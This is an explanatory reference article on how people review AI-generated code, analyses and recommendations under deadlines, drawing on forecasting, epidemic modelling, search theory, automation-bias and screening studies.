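# Human review of AI-generated analyses in time-critical decisions

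## What is reviewed, by whom, and what a deadline changes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write code, build statistical models and recommend what to do about individual cases, often in minutes. In many organisations, a person must approve the output before anyone acts on it. In this review, the person examines the output and can change or reject it. Review takes time, and some decisions cannot wait long, because a storm is approaching or someone is already attacking a website. This raises three practical questions. How should a person review an output while a decision waits? When does review stop the errors it is meant to stop? How far does it limit the speed that AI brings?

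On Saturday, October 25, 2025, Papin, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center, had until 11:00 a.m. to issue the official forecast for Melissa, which was still a tropical storm. Google DeepMind's AI weather model had simulated the storm 50 times, and in roughly 40 of those runs it became a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category. In the center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty" and forecast a peak of 135 knots, just under the 137 at which Category 5 begins. By the time the next forecast was due at 5:00 p.m., satellite images showed signs of a possible eye, and a physics-based regional model also had the storm reaching Category 5. Papin raised the forecast peak to 140 knots in the center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025). An Air Force crew measured Category 5 winds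 early on Monday, according to the center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025).

With hindsight, the AI runs were right on Saturday morning, and the forecaster held back for six hours. The delay did little harm, because the morning forecast already had Melissa striking Jamaica as a strong Category 4 and urged people there to finish their preparations that day. Papin noted in the evening that the practical difference between the two categories was very small. The morning forecast's track and intensity also leaned towards the AI model.

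Papin could judge the model's forecast using aircraft measurements, satellite images, competing models and the model's track record. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that the forecasters had spent months validating the model before Melissa formed. Papin could hardly check the model's reasoning, however. A former forecaster at the center told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster".

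### Code, analyses and recommendations

Errors look different in different kinds of output, and so does the work of finding them.

Software teams usually review code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that need approval before they become part of a program. Faulty code often still runs. UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* describes a 2026 flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, that let an attacker insert commands through one parameter of a database query. A site with this type of flaw, known as SQL injection, loads normally for visitors. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to imagine an input that the programmer never intended, which is equally hard whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

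The typical danger in a data analysis or statistical model is a silent error, which lets the analysis finish without an error message and yields a plausible result. *EpidemIQs* (2025), which presents a team of AI agents that build epidemic models and write up the findings, reports an example. The first infected individuals in a simulation recovered too early, so the disease stopped spreading and the model understated the size and probability of the outbreak. The system completed its tasks successfully 79% of the time.

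An analysis can have weaknesses even when no line of it is wrong. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) describes an agent that compared four vaccination strategies for an imaginary respiratory virus in Italy, with a limit of 55,000 hospital beds. In the printed run, slow vaccination left hospitals over the limit for 29 days, compared with 33 days with no vaccine, while rapid vaccination kept the peak below 3,500 beds. The agent concluded that speed of rollout mattered most. But the prompt had described the vaccination rates only as "low" and "high". The agent chose 0.1% and 1% of the population per day, and chose other values in other runs. An official who read only the results table could easily mistake the result for slow vaccination for a finding about vaccines, when it depends heavily on a number the agent chose. The agent's report also gave the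 transmission rate as 0.0359742, with far more digits than the assumptions support.

A recommendation about one case concerns a single person, claim or object. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tests an assistant for courts deciding whether to rule against a party who never answered a lawsuit. The assistant flags legal requirements that a filing appears not to meet and cites the documents. It can err by flagging a requirement that the filing meets or by failing to flag one that it doesn't. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case, so they have only that long to catch a wrong flag.

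In all of these cases, a reviewer could easily catch a crash or an absurd number. But current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of trust in AI among American military cadets and the general public. Defaulting to suspicion is also risky, because much of the output is good. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), the system wrote or rebuilt 14 forecasting strategies that beat the official American ensemble forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions over a three-week test period. A health department that rejected such forecasts would have been worse informed.

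### Where the person stands

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms, which place a person in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, as the court staff do. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in on exceptions, so they need the power to stop it. A person over the loop sets the objectives and checks overall performance afterwards. Only approval before action is review in the strict sense. Supervision can cut harm short once it has begun, and examining a decision afterwards can improve later decisions but not the one examined.

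The right form of review depends heavily on the time available. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and attack software, proposes that an action should wait for approval only if there is more time to decide than a competent reviewer needs. When there is less, the paper recommends letting the system act within preset limits under a person who can halt it, with drills to show that the halt works before the consequences arrive. This is more honest than requiring approvals that nobody has time to consider, but it works only if the supervisor can halt the system before it does the harm, such as wiping a database.

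The reviewer also needs the skill to judge the output and the authority to reject it. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report that in some organisations, "content creators" use generative AI to produce reports and proposals, sometimes in fields they do not know, and send them to subject experts for a "sanity check". The experts carry the responsibility, but when overloaded they sometimes let problems pass. Tate and Yang warn that if these experts resign, their employers may replace them with junior colleagues who are readier to trust the AI and approve its output.

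### Four possible results

A reviewer can err by letting a faulty output through or by stopping or spoiling a sound one. Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and that 5% of them contain an error that matters (the error rate, *q*). The reviewer stops or corrects 70% of the faulty outputs (the catch rate) and wrongly stops or spoils 2% of the sound ones. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

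| | Reviewer stops or changes it | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty output** | 35 (error caught) | 15 (escaped error) | 50 |
| **Sound output** | 19 (false rejection) | 931 (sound output passed) | 950 |
| **Total** | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

An escaped error is one that passes review and is then acted on. A false rejection is a sound output that the reviewer stops or makes worse. Both cause harm, and time pressure makes a false rejection more harmful than usual because the decision has to wait for a replacement.

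The reviewer in the table makes the right call on 966 outputs out of 1,000. Someone who approved everything unread would be almost as accurate, with 950 right calls, but would stop none of the 35 errors the reviewer stops. Such a review step is a rubber stamp, meaning that it approves outputs without being able to catch the errors it is there to catch. A conscientious expert with forty seconds per case, or with no authority to reject an output, is also a rubber stamp. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. Proper tests of a review step go beyond checking for overrides and measure the share of errors caught.

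The figures also change as AI improves. If the error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer behaves as before, the reviewer catches 7 of the 10 errors but still wrongly rejects about 20 sound outputs. Nearly three out of four interventions would then be mistaken. Whether the review is still worth doing depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false rejection, and on how much harm the delay does.

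### Fixed hours and running costs

A decision is time-critical when the time spent checking can itself do harm. There may be a deadline after which the output is useless or the decision is made by default, or there may be no deadline but each further minute of waiting adds harm.

The WordPress case involved both. Attacks began ninety minutes after the fix was released, so the owner of an exposed site who tested the fix before installing it was at risk for as long as the testing lasted. The American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with one of the two linked flaws. An agency that finished in the second hour and one that finished in the seventieth both met that deadline, though the later one had been exposed for much longer. The urgency remained in dispute. According to UT Austin, WordPress rated one flaw 9.8, while CISA's analysts rated it 7.5.

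When the deadline is fixed, finishing a review early has little benefit beyond freeing time for other work, so it makes sense to use the time available. The reviewer can plan backwards from the deadline, start with whatever would change the decision, and choose in advance what to send out if the check is unfinished, such as last week's model or the previous forecast.

When harm accumulates by the minute, every minute of checking adds to it. Reviewers should stop once another minute of checking would prevent less harm than the delay causes, though applying this rule takes some mathematics. They should also look for a stopgap that limits the harm while they check. For instance, the owner of a vulnerable site can take it offline for an hour, which turns visitors away but keeps attackers out. It is easy to treat accumulating harm as if it were a fixed deadline, and this leads people to use all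 the time available when they should have stopped sooner.

On Saturday, Papin faced a fairly forgiving combination of the two. The storm was moving and Jamaica had little time, but another forecast was due in six hours, so Papin could hold back a doubtful claim and still include it later if more evidence supported it. Many reviewers have no second opportunity and must finish all their checking before they approve, as with a large irrevocable payment.

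### Producing in minutes, understanding in hours

AI has changed how the time before a deadline is divided between producing an analysis and understanding it. The agent that compared the vaccination strategies took just under ten minutes and cost about $3 on average. To judge its answer, an epidemiologist would still have to go through the model's structure and the contact data and vaccination rates that the agent had filled in. Tate and Yang describe a similar change in office work. They write that a 50-page report takes its creator 15 to 30 minutes and its reviewer hours. By their account, the reviewer now does more than 80% of the total work, whereas the author of a draft used to do about 80%.

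The length of an output is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a short answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. The reviewer matters as much as the text, since a claim that an expert can judge in minutes may take a novice days. More capable models can help with checking, but they also produce more material and lead people to work in fields they do not know. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term verification debt for validation work still outstanding when someone builds on a result. Taking on some of this debt is often reasonable under a deadline, but it causes problems when nobody records it and the next analyst treats the unchecked figure as established.

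*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more but passes two wrong figures on to whoever relies on the brief. This analyst may have over-trusted the AI, which means believing that it errs less often than it does, or may have known the risk but not had to bear the consequences.

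Volume makes this worse. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are expensive, real review is possible only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the reviewers' available time. A reviewer with six hours a day can check ten briefs at the careful analyst's pace of 36 minutes each. If AI lets colleagues draft forty, each brief gets nine minutes, but the reviewer's signature doesn't show the difference. *Flow-by-Flow* reports a similar effect in patent offices, without AI. When examiners receive a promotion that cuts their hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

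### Automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output against other evidence or to miss what the system does not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard names for its two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not point to it. A court clerk makes an error of commission by rejecting a sound filing that the AI assistant wrongly flagged, and an error of omission by not looking for a missing document because the assistant did not flag it.

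Researchers can detect errors of commission by recording a person's answer before and after the advice appears. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, follows an earlier proposal to count the cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion. Comparing the two answers does not reveal omissions, because somebody has to know independently what was there to find. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure strengthens the bias.

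Automation bias is also distinct from over-trust. A reviewer may know how often the machine is wrong and still fail to act on that knowledge, because disagreeing takes work. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction required extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort finding is a problem for anyone designing a review step, because most software lets reviewers approve with one click but requires reasons for a rejection.

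## Deciding how long to check

The longer a reviewer checks an output, the more likely they are to find any error in it. But each extra minute delays the decision and usually raises the chance of finding an error by less than the minute before. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for something that may not be there, gives a way to work out when to stop.

### Checking as a search

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed search theory for the US Navy in the 1940s. The US Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives its central formula from an observer who crosses an area at random, looking for an object that stays still. If the observer's path is divided into many short stretches, each has the same small chance of passing close enough to the object to detect it. The observer fails to find the object only by missing it on every stretch, so the probability of failure is the product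 of the chances of missing it on each one. That probability shrinks exponentially as the search goes on.

A reviewer looking for an error in an AI output is in a similar position. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The second five minutes adds 23 percentage points and the third adds only 9.

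### When another minute stops paying

Lijo uses this formula to model AI-assisted work. An AI output contains an error with probability *q*. If the reviewer finds it, the repair takes *R* minutes. If it escapes, somebody later spends *c* minutes dealing with the consequences, and *c* is larger than *R*. Measuring everything in minutes makes it possible to add up the expected cost of checking for *V* minutes:

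V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ) c

The first term is the time spent checking, the second is the expected cost of repairs, and the third is the expected cost of escaped errors.

To find the best stopping point, consider a reviewer who has already checked for *V* minutes and found nothing. At the outset, the chance that the output would contain an error and that *V* minutes of checking would miss it was q e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds such an error with a probability of roughly 1/κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. So the reviewer should plan to stop when the expected saving from another minute, q e^(−V/κ)(c − R)/κ, has fallen to one minute. Solving for *V* gives

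best checking time = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold *q*† is the error rate at which even the first minute of checking brings just enough benefit to offset the harm from the delay. If the AI errs less often than that, the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, so the threshold *q*† is about 0.85%. If 10% of outputs contain an error, the first minute of checking has about a 2% chance of finding one. Finding it would save 590 minutes, so the expected saving from that first minute is nearly 12 minutes. The expected saving from each further minute falls, and is down to one minute once the reviewer has checked for 12.3 minutes. At that point 0.85% of outputs still contain an undetected error, so the reviewer has caught more than nine in ten errors.

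The rule is the simplest case of a result on dividing search effort among several places, which Koopman (1957) set out in *The Theory of Search*. Industrial engineers later applied the idea to factory inspection. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balances the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors, both for inspectors who set their own pace and for those whose pace is set for them.

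Lijo concludes that a better AI can shorten checking without reducing the number of errors that escape it. Suppose that a new system errs in 1% of outputs instead of 10%. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to less than one, but the share of outputs with an escaped error stays at 0.85%. The reviewer stops when the chance of an undetected error falls to a threshold that depends on κ, *R* and *c*, but not on the AI's initial error rate. A better system starts closer to that threshold, so the reviewer reaches it sooner. Further improvements in the AI reduce the number of escaped errors only when the error rate falls below *q*† and the reviewer stops checking altogether.

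Making outputs easier to check improves quality. If links to sources or built-in tests halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer in the example would check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and 0.42% of outputs would still contain an error after review instead of 0.85%. A higher *c* also lowers the threshold, so reviewers should let fewer errors through when errors do more harm.

### When waiting does harm

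Lijo's model counts the reviewer's time but leaves out the cost of delay. The following extension is this reference's own.

Let each minute of waiting do as much harm as *d* minutes of the reviewer's time are worth. A minute of checking then costs 1 + *d* minutes, and so does a minute of repair, because the decision has to wait for both. The best checking time is still κ ln(q/q†), but the threshold becomes

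q† = κ(1 + d)/(c − (1 + d)R)

as long as *c* is larger than (1 + *d*)*R*. If it isn't, repairing an error costs at least as much as letting it through, and there is no point in looking for one.

The table applies this to the same example, with *q* = 10%, κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600. The last row is for a fixed deadline with no other harm from delay.

| Situation | Checking time | Outputs with an escaped error |
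|---|---|---|
| No cost of delay (*d* = 0) | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| Each minute of delay costs three (*d* = 3) | 5.1 minutes | 3.6% |
| Each minute of delay costs nine (*d* = 9) | None | 10% |
| Five minutes left before a fixed deadline | 5 minutes | 3.7% |

When *d* is 3, a reviewer who checks for the usual 12.3 minutes does almost as badly as one who doesn't check. The expected total loss is 58 minutes, compared with 60 for approving the output unread and 45 for stopping after 5.1 minutes. Checking prevents some errors, but a 12.3-minute delay does nearly as much harm as those errors would have done.

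The reviewer with *d* = 3 and the reviewer with a fixed deadline check for almost the same time and miss almost the same share of errors. But if the deadline is extended by five minutes, the reviewer with the deadline should use all the extra time, which cuts the escape rate to 1.4%. The reviewer with *d* = 3 should still stop after 5.1 minutes.

A fixed deadline also limits what the reviewer can do about an error. In the example, a repair takes ten minutes, so a reviewer with five minutes left can only withhold the output and use whatever fallback they have prepared. In the table's 3.7%, a withheld output counts as a caught error.

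A stopgap, such as taking a vulnerable site partly offline, lengthens the best checking time. If it cuts *d* from 3 to 1, the best time rises to 8.8 minutes and the escape rate falls to 1.7%. Putting a stopgap in place can be a better use of the first minute than starting to read the analysis.

Reviewers rarely know *d* precisely, but a rough estimate is often good enough. A reviewer who assumes *d* is 1 when it is 3 checks for 8.8 minutes instead of 5.1, which adds only about four minutes to an expected total loss of 45 minutes.

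When an AI system works in steps, the reviewer may also be able to start checking before it finishes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervised AI agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checking along the way instead of only at the end cut the total time by 13.5% on average, and each check was quicker because people had to consider only the latest steps. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, because less work had to be redone, but made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late. So early checks are most useful where an early mistake would invalidate everything after it, as with the choice of data for an epidemic model.

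### Trusting too much and too little

A reviewer can follow the rule perfectly and still check for the wrong length of time, because they have the wrong idea of *q*. Suppose that a reviewer over-trusts the AI and believes that it errs *m* times less often than it does. With no cost of delay, and as long as the reviewer still does some checking, Lijo shows that the expected loss is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

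Stopping earlier saves the reviewer κ ln *m* minutes of checking but lets *m* times as many errors through, which loses an extra κ(*m* − 1) minutes. As *m* rises, the time lost grows linearly, while the time saved grows more and more slowly.

In the example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% checks for less than a minute. They finish about 12 minutes sooner than a well-informed reviewer, but 8.5% of their outputs contain an escaped error. Once somebody has dealt with those errors, the reviewer's mistake has wasted 33.5 minutes per output. A reviewer who instead believes that every output contains an error checks for 11.5 minutes longer than necessary, but catching more errors saves some of that time, so the overall loss is only 7 minutes. Lijo therefore advises erring on the side of suspicion.

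That advice doesn't always hold when waiting does harm. With *d* = 3, the reviewer who believes in a 1% error rate doesn't check at all and loses about 15 minutes compared with the best policy. The reviewer who suspects every output checks for nearly 17 minutes and loses 28. An over-trusting reviewer can't check for less than zero minutes, so their loss is limited, but a suspicious one can keep delaying the decision. When delay does a lot of harm, knowing the actual error rate is therefore more useful than being cautious by default.

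Lijo tested the effects of over-trust with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer instead of a person. The model checked AI-drafted briefs that each gave nine figures from three companies' filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worth doing if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

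In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it looked things up in every draft and let no errors through. When Lijo instead told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Using the time values in the instructions, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

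The errors got through because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did, it corrected the wrong figure. In a third group of 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this made little difference. In 26 of those reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

In a separate test with truthful error rates, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, instead of following the formula's smooth curve. It switched from none to all nine as the error rate passed the point where a full check became worthwhile. A partial check would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

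The experiment supports the prediction that over-trust makes review faster and worse, at least for one AI model with explicit prices in its instructions. People might respond quite differently to a stated error rate, partly because they get tired and aren't given a price for each lookup.

### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Some evidence from people fits the same pattern. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a problem that the researchers designed to be difficult for GPT-4, the AI model some participants could use. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews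 pointed to a different answer.

Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them chose the right brand. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those who also had an overview of how to write prompts took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right.

Whether the time saved was worth the extra mistakes depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the increase in the share of wrong answers, which gives 49 minutes for the group with GPT-4 alone and 47 for the group with the overview. So using GPT-4 on this problem was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. That is only slightly longer than the whole task took by hand, and a wrong recommendation to a chief executive would probably do far more harm than the loss of 48 minutes.

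When delay does harm, each minute saved is worth 1 + *d* minutes, so the break-even loss from a wrong answer rises in proportion. If *d* is 3, GPT-4 would be the better choice whenever a wrong answer wasted less than about three hours. A faster but less accurate method can therefore be right in an emergency if its mistakes are easy to reverse.

It isn't clear why the consultants made more mistakes. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". This sounds like over-trust or automation bias, but Lijo points out that a consultant with an accurate view of GPT-4 might also have checked little if a mistake in the experiment had few consequences. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell participants the error rate.

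The wrong answers were also well written. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked graders who didn't know the right answer to rate each recommendation on a ten-point scale for how coherent and persuasive it was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those who had used GPT-4 scored between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher than those who hadn't. A manager who judges a report by how well it is argued would find these mistakes harder to spot, which means a larger κ in the search model.

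GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers chose this problem because the model would struggle with it. On 18 other tasks that suited the model better, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often current systems mislead consultants, but the break-even calculation works for any system with measured speed and accuracy.

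### How well the assumptions hold

The formula depends on several simplifications, and some of them affect its conclusions more than others.

In *Two-component model of security inspection* (Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger), 416 airport screeners looked for bombs in 40 X-ray images of bags. The exponential detection curve fitted their results well, with an average r² above 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, the curve levels off where more time no longer helps, because the remaining mistakes come from failing to recognise a bomb rather than failing to look at it. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), a paper on how soldiers find targets, also reports that the chance of success often stays below 1 even with unlimited time.

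This limit on the errors a reviewer can recognise undermines the claim that better AI saves checking time without reducing the number of errors that escape. Suppose that the reviewer in the original example, with no cost of delay, can recognise only 80% of errors however long they look. They should then check for 11.2 minutes, and 2.8% of outputs will contain an escaped error, including 2 percentage points from errors they could never recognise. If a better AI system halves the error rate to 5%, the escape rate falls to 1.8%. When reviewers can't recognise many of the errors, as is likely with silent errors in a statistical analysis, a more accurate system improves quality, and extra checking time is a poor substitute for it.

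A reviewer who checks systematically can do better than the curve. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, random search is a lower bound for an organised one, because a random searcher covers some places twice and others not at all. A perfect sweep, which covers each place once, would find everything in the time a random search takes to find 63%. In the running example, it would take only five minutes and miss nothing. Each minute of such a sweep is equally useful, so it makes sense either to finish it or not to start. Few reviews are this tidy, but a reviewer with five minutes is clearly better off tracing a list of figures than rereading whatever catches their eye.

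In practice, κ is not fixed. Celik and Al-Hashimi say that checking time depends partly on how novel a contribution is and what evidence is available. It also varies between people. In one experiment with 42 observers, described in *What probability distribution describes search?*, the best searched 75% to 85% faster than the average. A time limit based on a team's average would be too short for some reviewers and longer than others need.

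Lijo's model assumes one error per output, but real outputs can contain several, and an error in one figure may be a sign of more. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives stopping times for a random number of defects. Lijo's model also assumes that the reviewer keeps checking for the planned time after finding an error. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead, the best policy lets through slightly fewer errors when the AI is worse, with an escape rate of 0.77% at *q* = 10% and 0.60% at *q* = 30%. The difference is too small to matter much in practice.

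More seriously, Lijo's model omits false rejections, each of which leads to an unnecessary repair. At *d* = 3, a needless ten-minute repair wastes 40 minutes. A reviewer who often raises false alarms should therefore check for less time than the formula recommends, or get a second opinion before sending an output back.

Reviewers don't usually know the error rate *q*, which can vary greatly from one output to the next. Showing that it is below the threshold in Lijo's example takes hundreds of audits that find no errors. Reviewers may choose better what to check if the system shows where it is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw the AI's uncertainty about particular relations in its answer searched the web in about 34% of cases when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. Participants who saw no uncertainty information, or saw it only for individual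 fragments of text, didn't check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

The formula describes what a reviewer should do, and people follow it only in part. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, which agreed with an economic model of systematic search. But when they were looking for a single type of fault, only the type of fault affected how long they searched, and the defect rate and the cost of a miss made no difference. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) tested ten people on a more complex task and found that they often fell back on simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan. Both studies were small and involved a very different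 kind of inspection, but they suggest that telling reviewers the stakes may not change how long they check. An organisation may have to set the checking time itself.

Lijo's reviewer counts all the harm from an escaped error, even when it falls on somebody else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, workers choose how much to verify based on their own gains and losses, which differ from their employer's. Some workers then rationally check too little, even though they know exactly how reliable the AI is. In the running example, if an escaped error loses the organisation 600 minutes but the reviewer only 60, the reviewer's own threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, and the best checking time for them falls from 12.3 minutes to zero. Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can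 lead one to verify the AI's work and the other to accept it unchecked.

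## What time pressure and rare errors do to a reviewer's judgement

The search model covers how long it takes to come across an error. A reviewer who notices something odd must still decide whether it is an error, and may accept a faulty output or reject a sound one. If hurried reviewers let more faulty outputs through, they may have become worse at recognising errors, or they may recognise them as well as before but have become more reluctant to reject anything. These problems need different remedies, and the catch rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

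### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily the reviewer rejects outputs. It assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the levels overlap because some errors look harmless and some sound work looks odd. The reviewer rejects any output that arouses more suspicion than a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the difference between the average suspicion that faulty and sound outputs arouse, measured in standard deviations.

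If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of output, the catch rate and the false rejection rate (the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects) are enough to calculate both quantities:

sensitivity (d′) = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

threshold (c) = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. A threshold of 0 is neutral, and a positive one means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

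The reviewer in the first section's example caught 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejected 2% of sound ones. These rates have z values of 0.524 and −2.054, which give a sensitivity of 2.58 and a threshold of 0.76. The table compares this reviewer with three invented colleagues, each checking 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Threshold | Errors caught (of 50) | Sound outputs rejected (of 950) |
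|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.58 | 0.76 | 35 | 19 |
| Readier to reject | 2.58 | 0 | 45 | 94 |
| More reluctant to reject | 2.58 | 1.26 | 25 | 5 |
| Worse at recognising errors | 1.80 | 0.76 | 28 | 46 |

The last two reviewers catch almost the same number of errors, but one wrongly rejects 5 sound outputs and the other 46. The reviewer with 5 wrong rejections would catch more errors by rejecting more readily. The reviewer with 46 would reject even more sound work that way, and instead needs more time, more training or outputs that are easier to check.

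### What a shorter countdown does

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how time pressure affects both quantities. They asked 45 people with no screening experience to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. Half of the bags contained a weapon.

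Participants with ten seconds judged 90.4% of the bags correctly, and those with five seconds 83.7%. The hurried group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, while its false alarm rate was only 4 points higher. They were worse at telling bags with weapons from bags without (sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96), and they wanted more evidence before they reported a weapon (the threshold rose from −0.24 to −0.05).

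The threshold may have risen partly because participants knew that the experiment counted a failure to answer in time as a report of no weapon. A review system that automatically approves an output when time runs out is similarly biased towards missing errors.

The mouse movements suggest what went wrong. Hurried participants uncovered the image faster, at 14.7% per second instead of 11.3%, but gave up sooner on bags without a weapon. They were also more accurate where they expected to find a weapon. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants found weapons equally well everywhere, but with five they were 4.8 points more accurate in the usual quarter. A hurried reviewer might similarly catch the mistakes an AI system usually makes but miss one in an unfamiliar place.

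In half of the trials, an automated aid indicated whether the bag contained a weapon. It was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were false alarms. Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and the hurried group showed no sign of relying on it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to rely on an aid that was no more accurate than they were. They note that earlier experiments, which did find greater reliance under pressure, used much tighter time limits.

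### Leaning on the machine

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on a machine that is clearly better than they are. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the public 78 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system gave the correct answer for 92.3% of the pairs, and participants were told this in the instructions.

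| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The first column follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. When participants had two seconds, they changed their answers most often and gained most from the system, nearly 15 percentage points compared with 12 when they had ten seconds. Their first answers were worse when they were hurried, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more chances to switch to its answer. The more frequent changes therefore don't necessarily mean that they trusted the system more.

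When the system was wrong about a pair, its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% with two seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 31% with ten, relative to their first answers. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of time pressure.

Participants also did worse than the system would have done alone. On average, they gave a wrong final answer for about 16 of the 78 pairs, while the system was wrong on about 6. They let many of the system's errors through, but even accepting all of them would explain only about 6 of their wrong answers. They must also have overruled the system at least about ten times when it was right.

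However, participants could no longer see the faces and the system gave no reasons, so they could only weigh its record against their own doubts. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. Those who had felt certain switched on 6.7% in both cases. A reviewer who can reopen the evidence is in a much better position. The result also calls for some caution because an earlier version of the experiment, which used faces that proved too easy, showed the same pattern but did not reach statistical significance.

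### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

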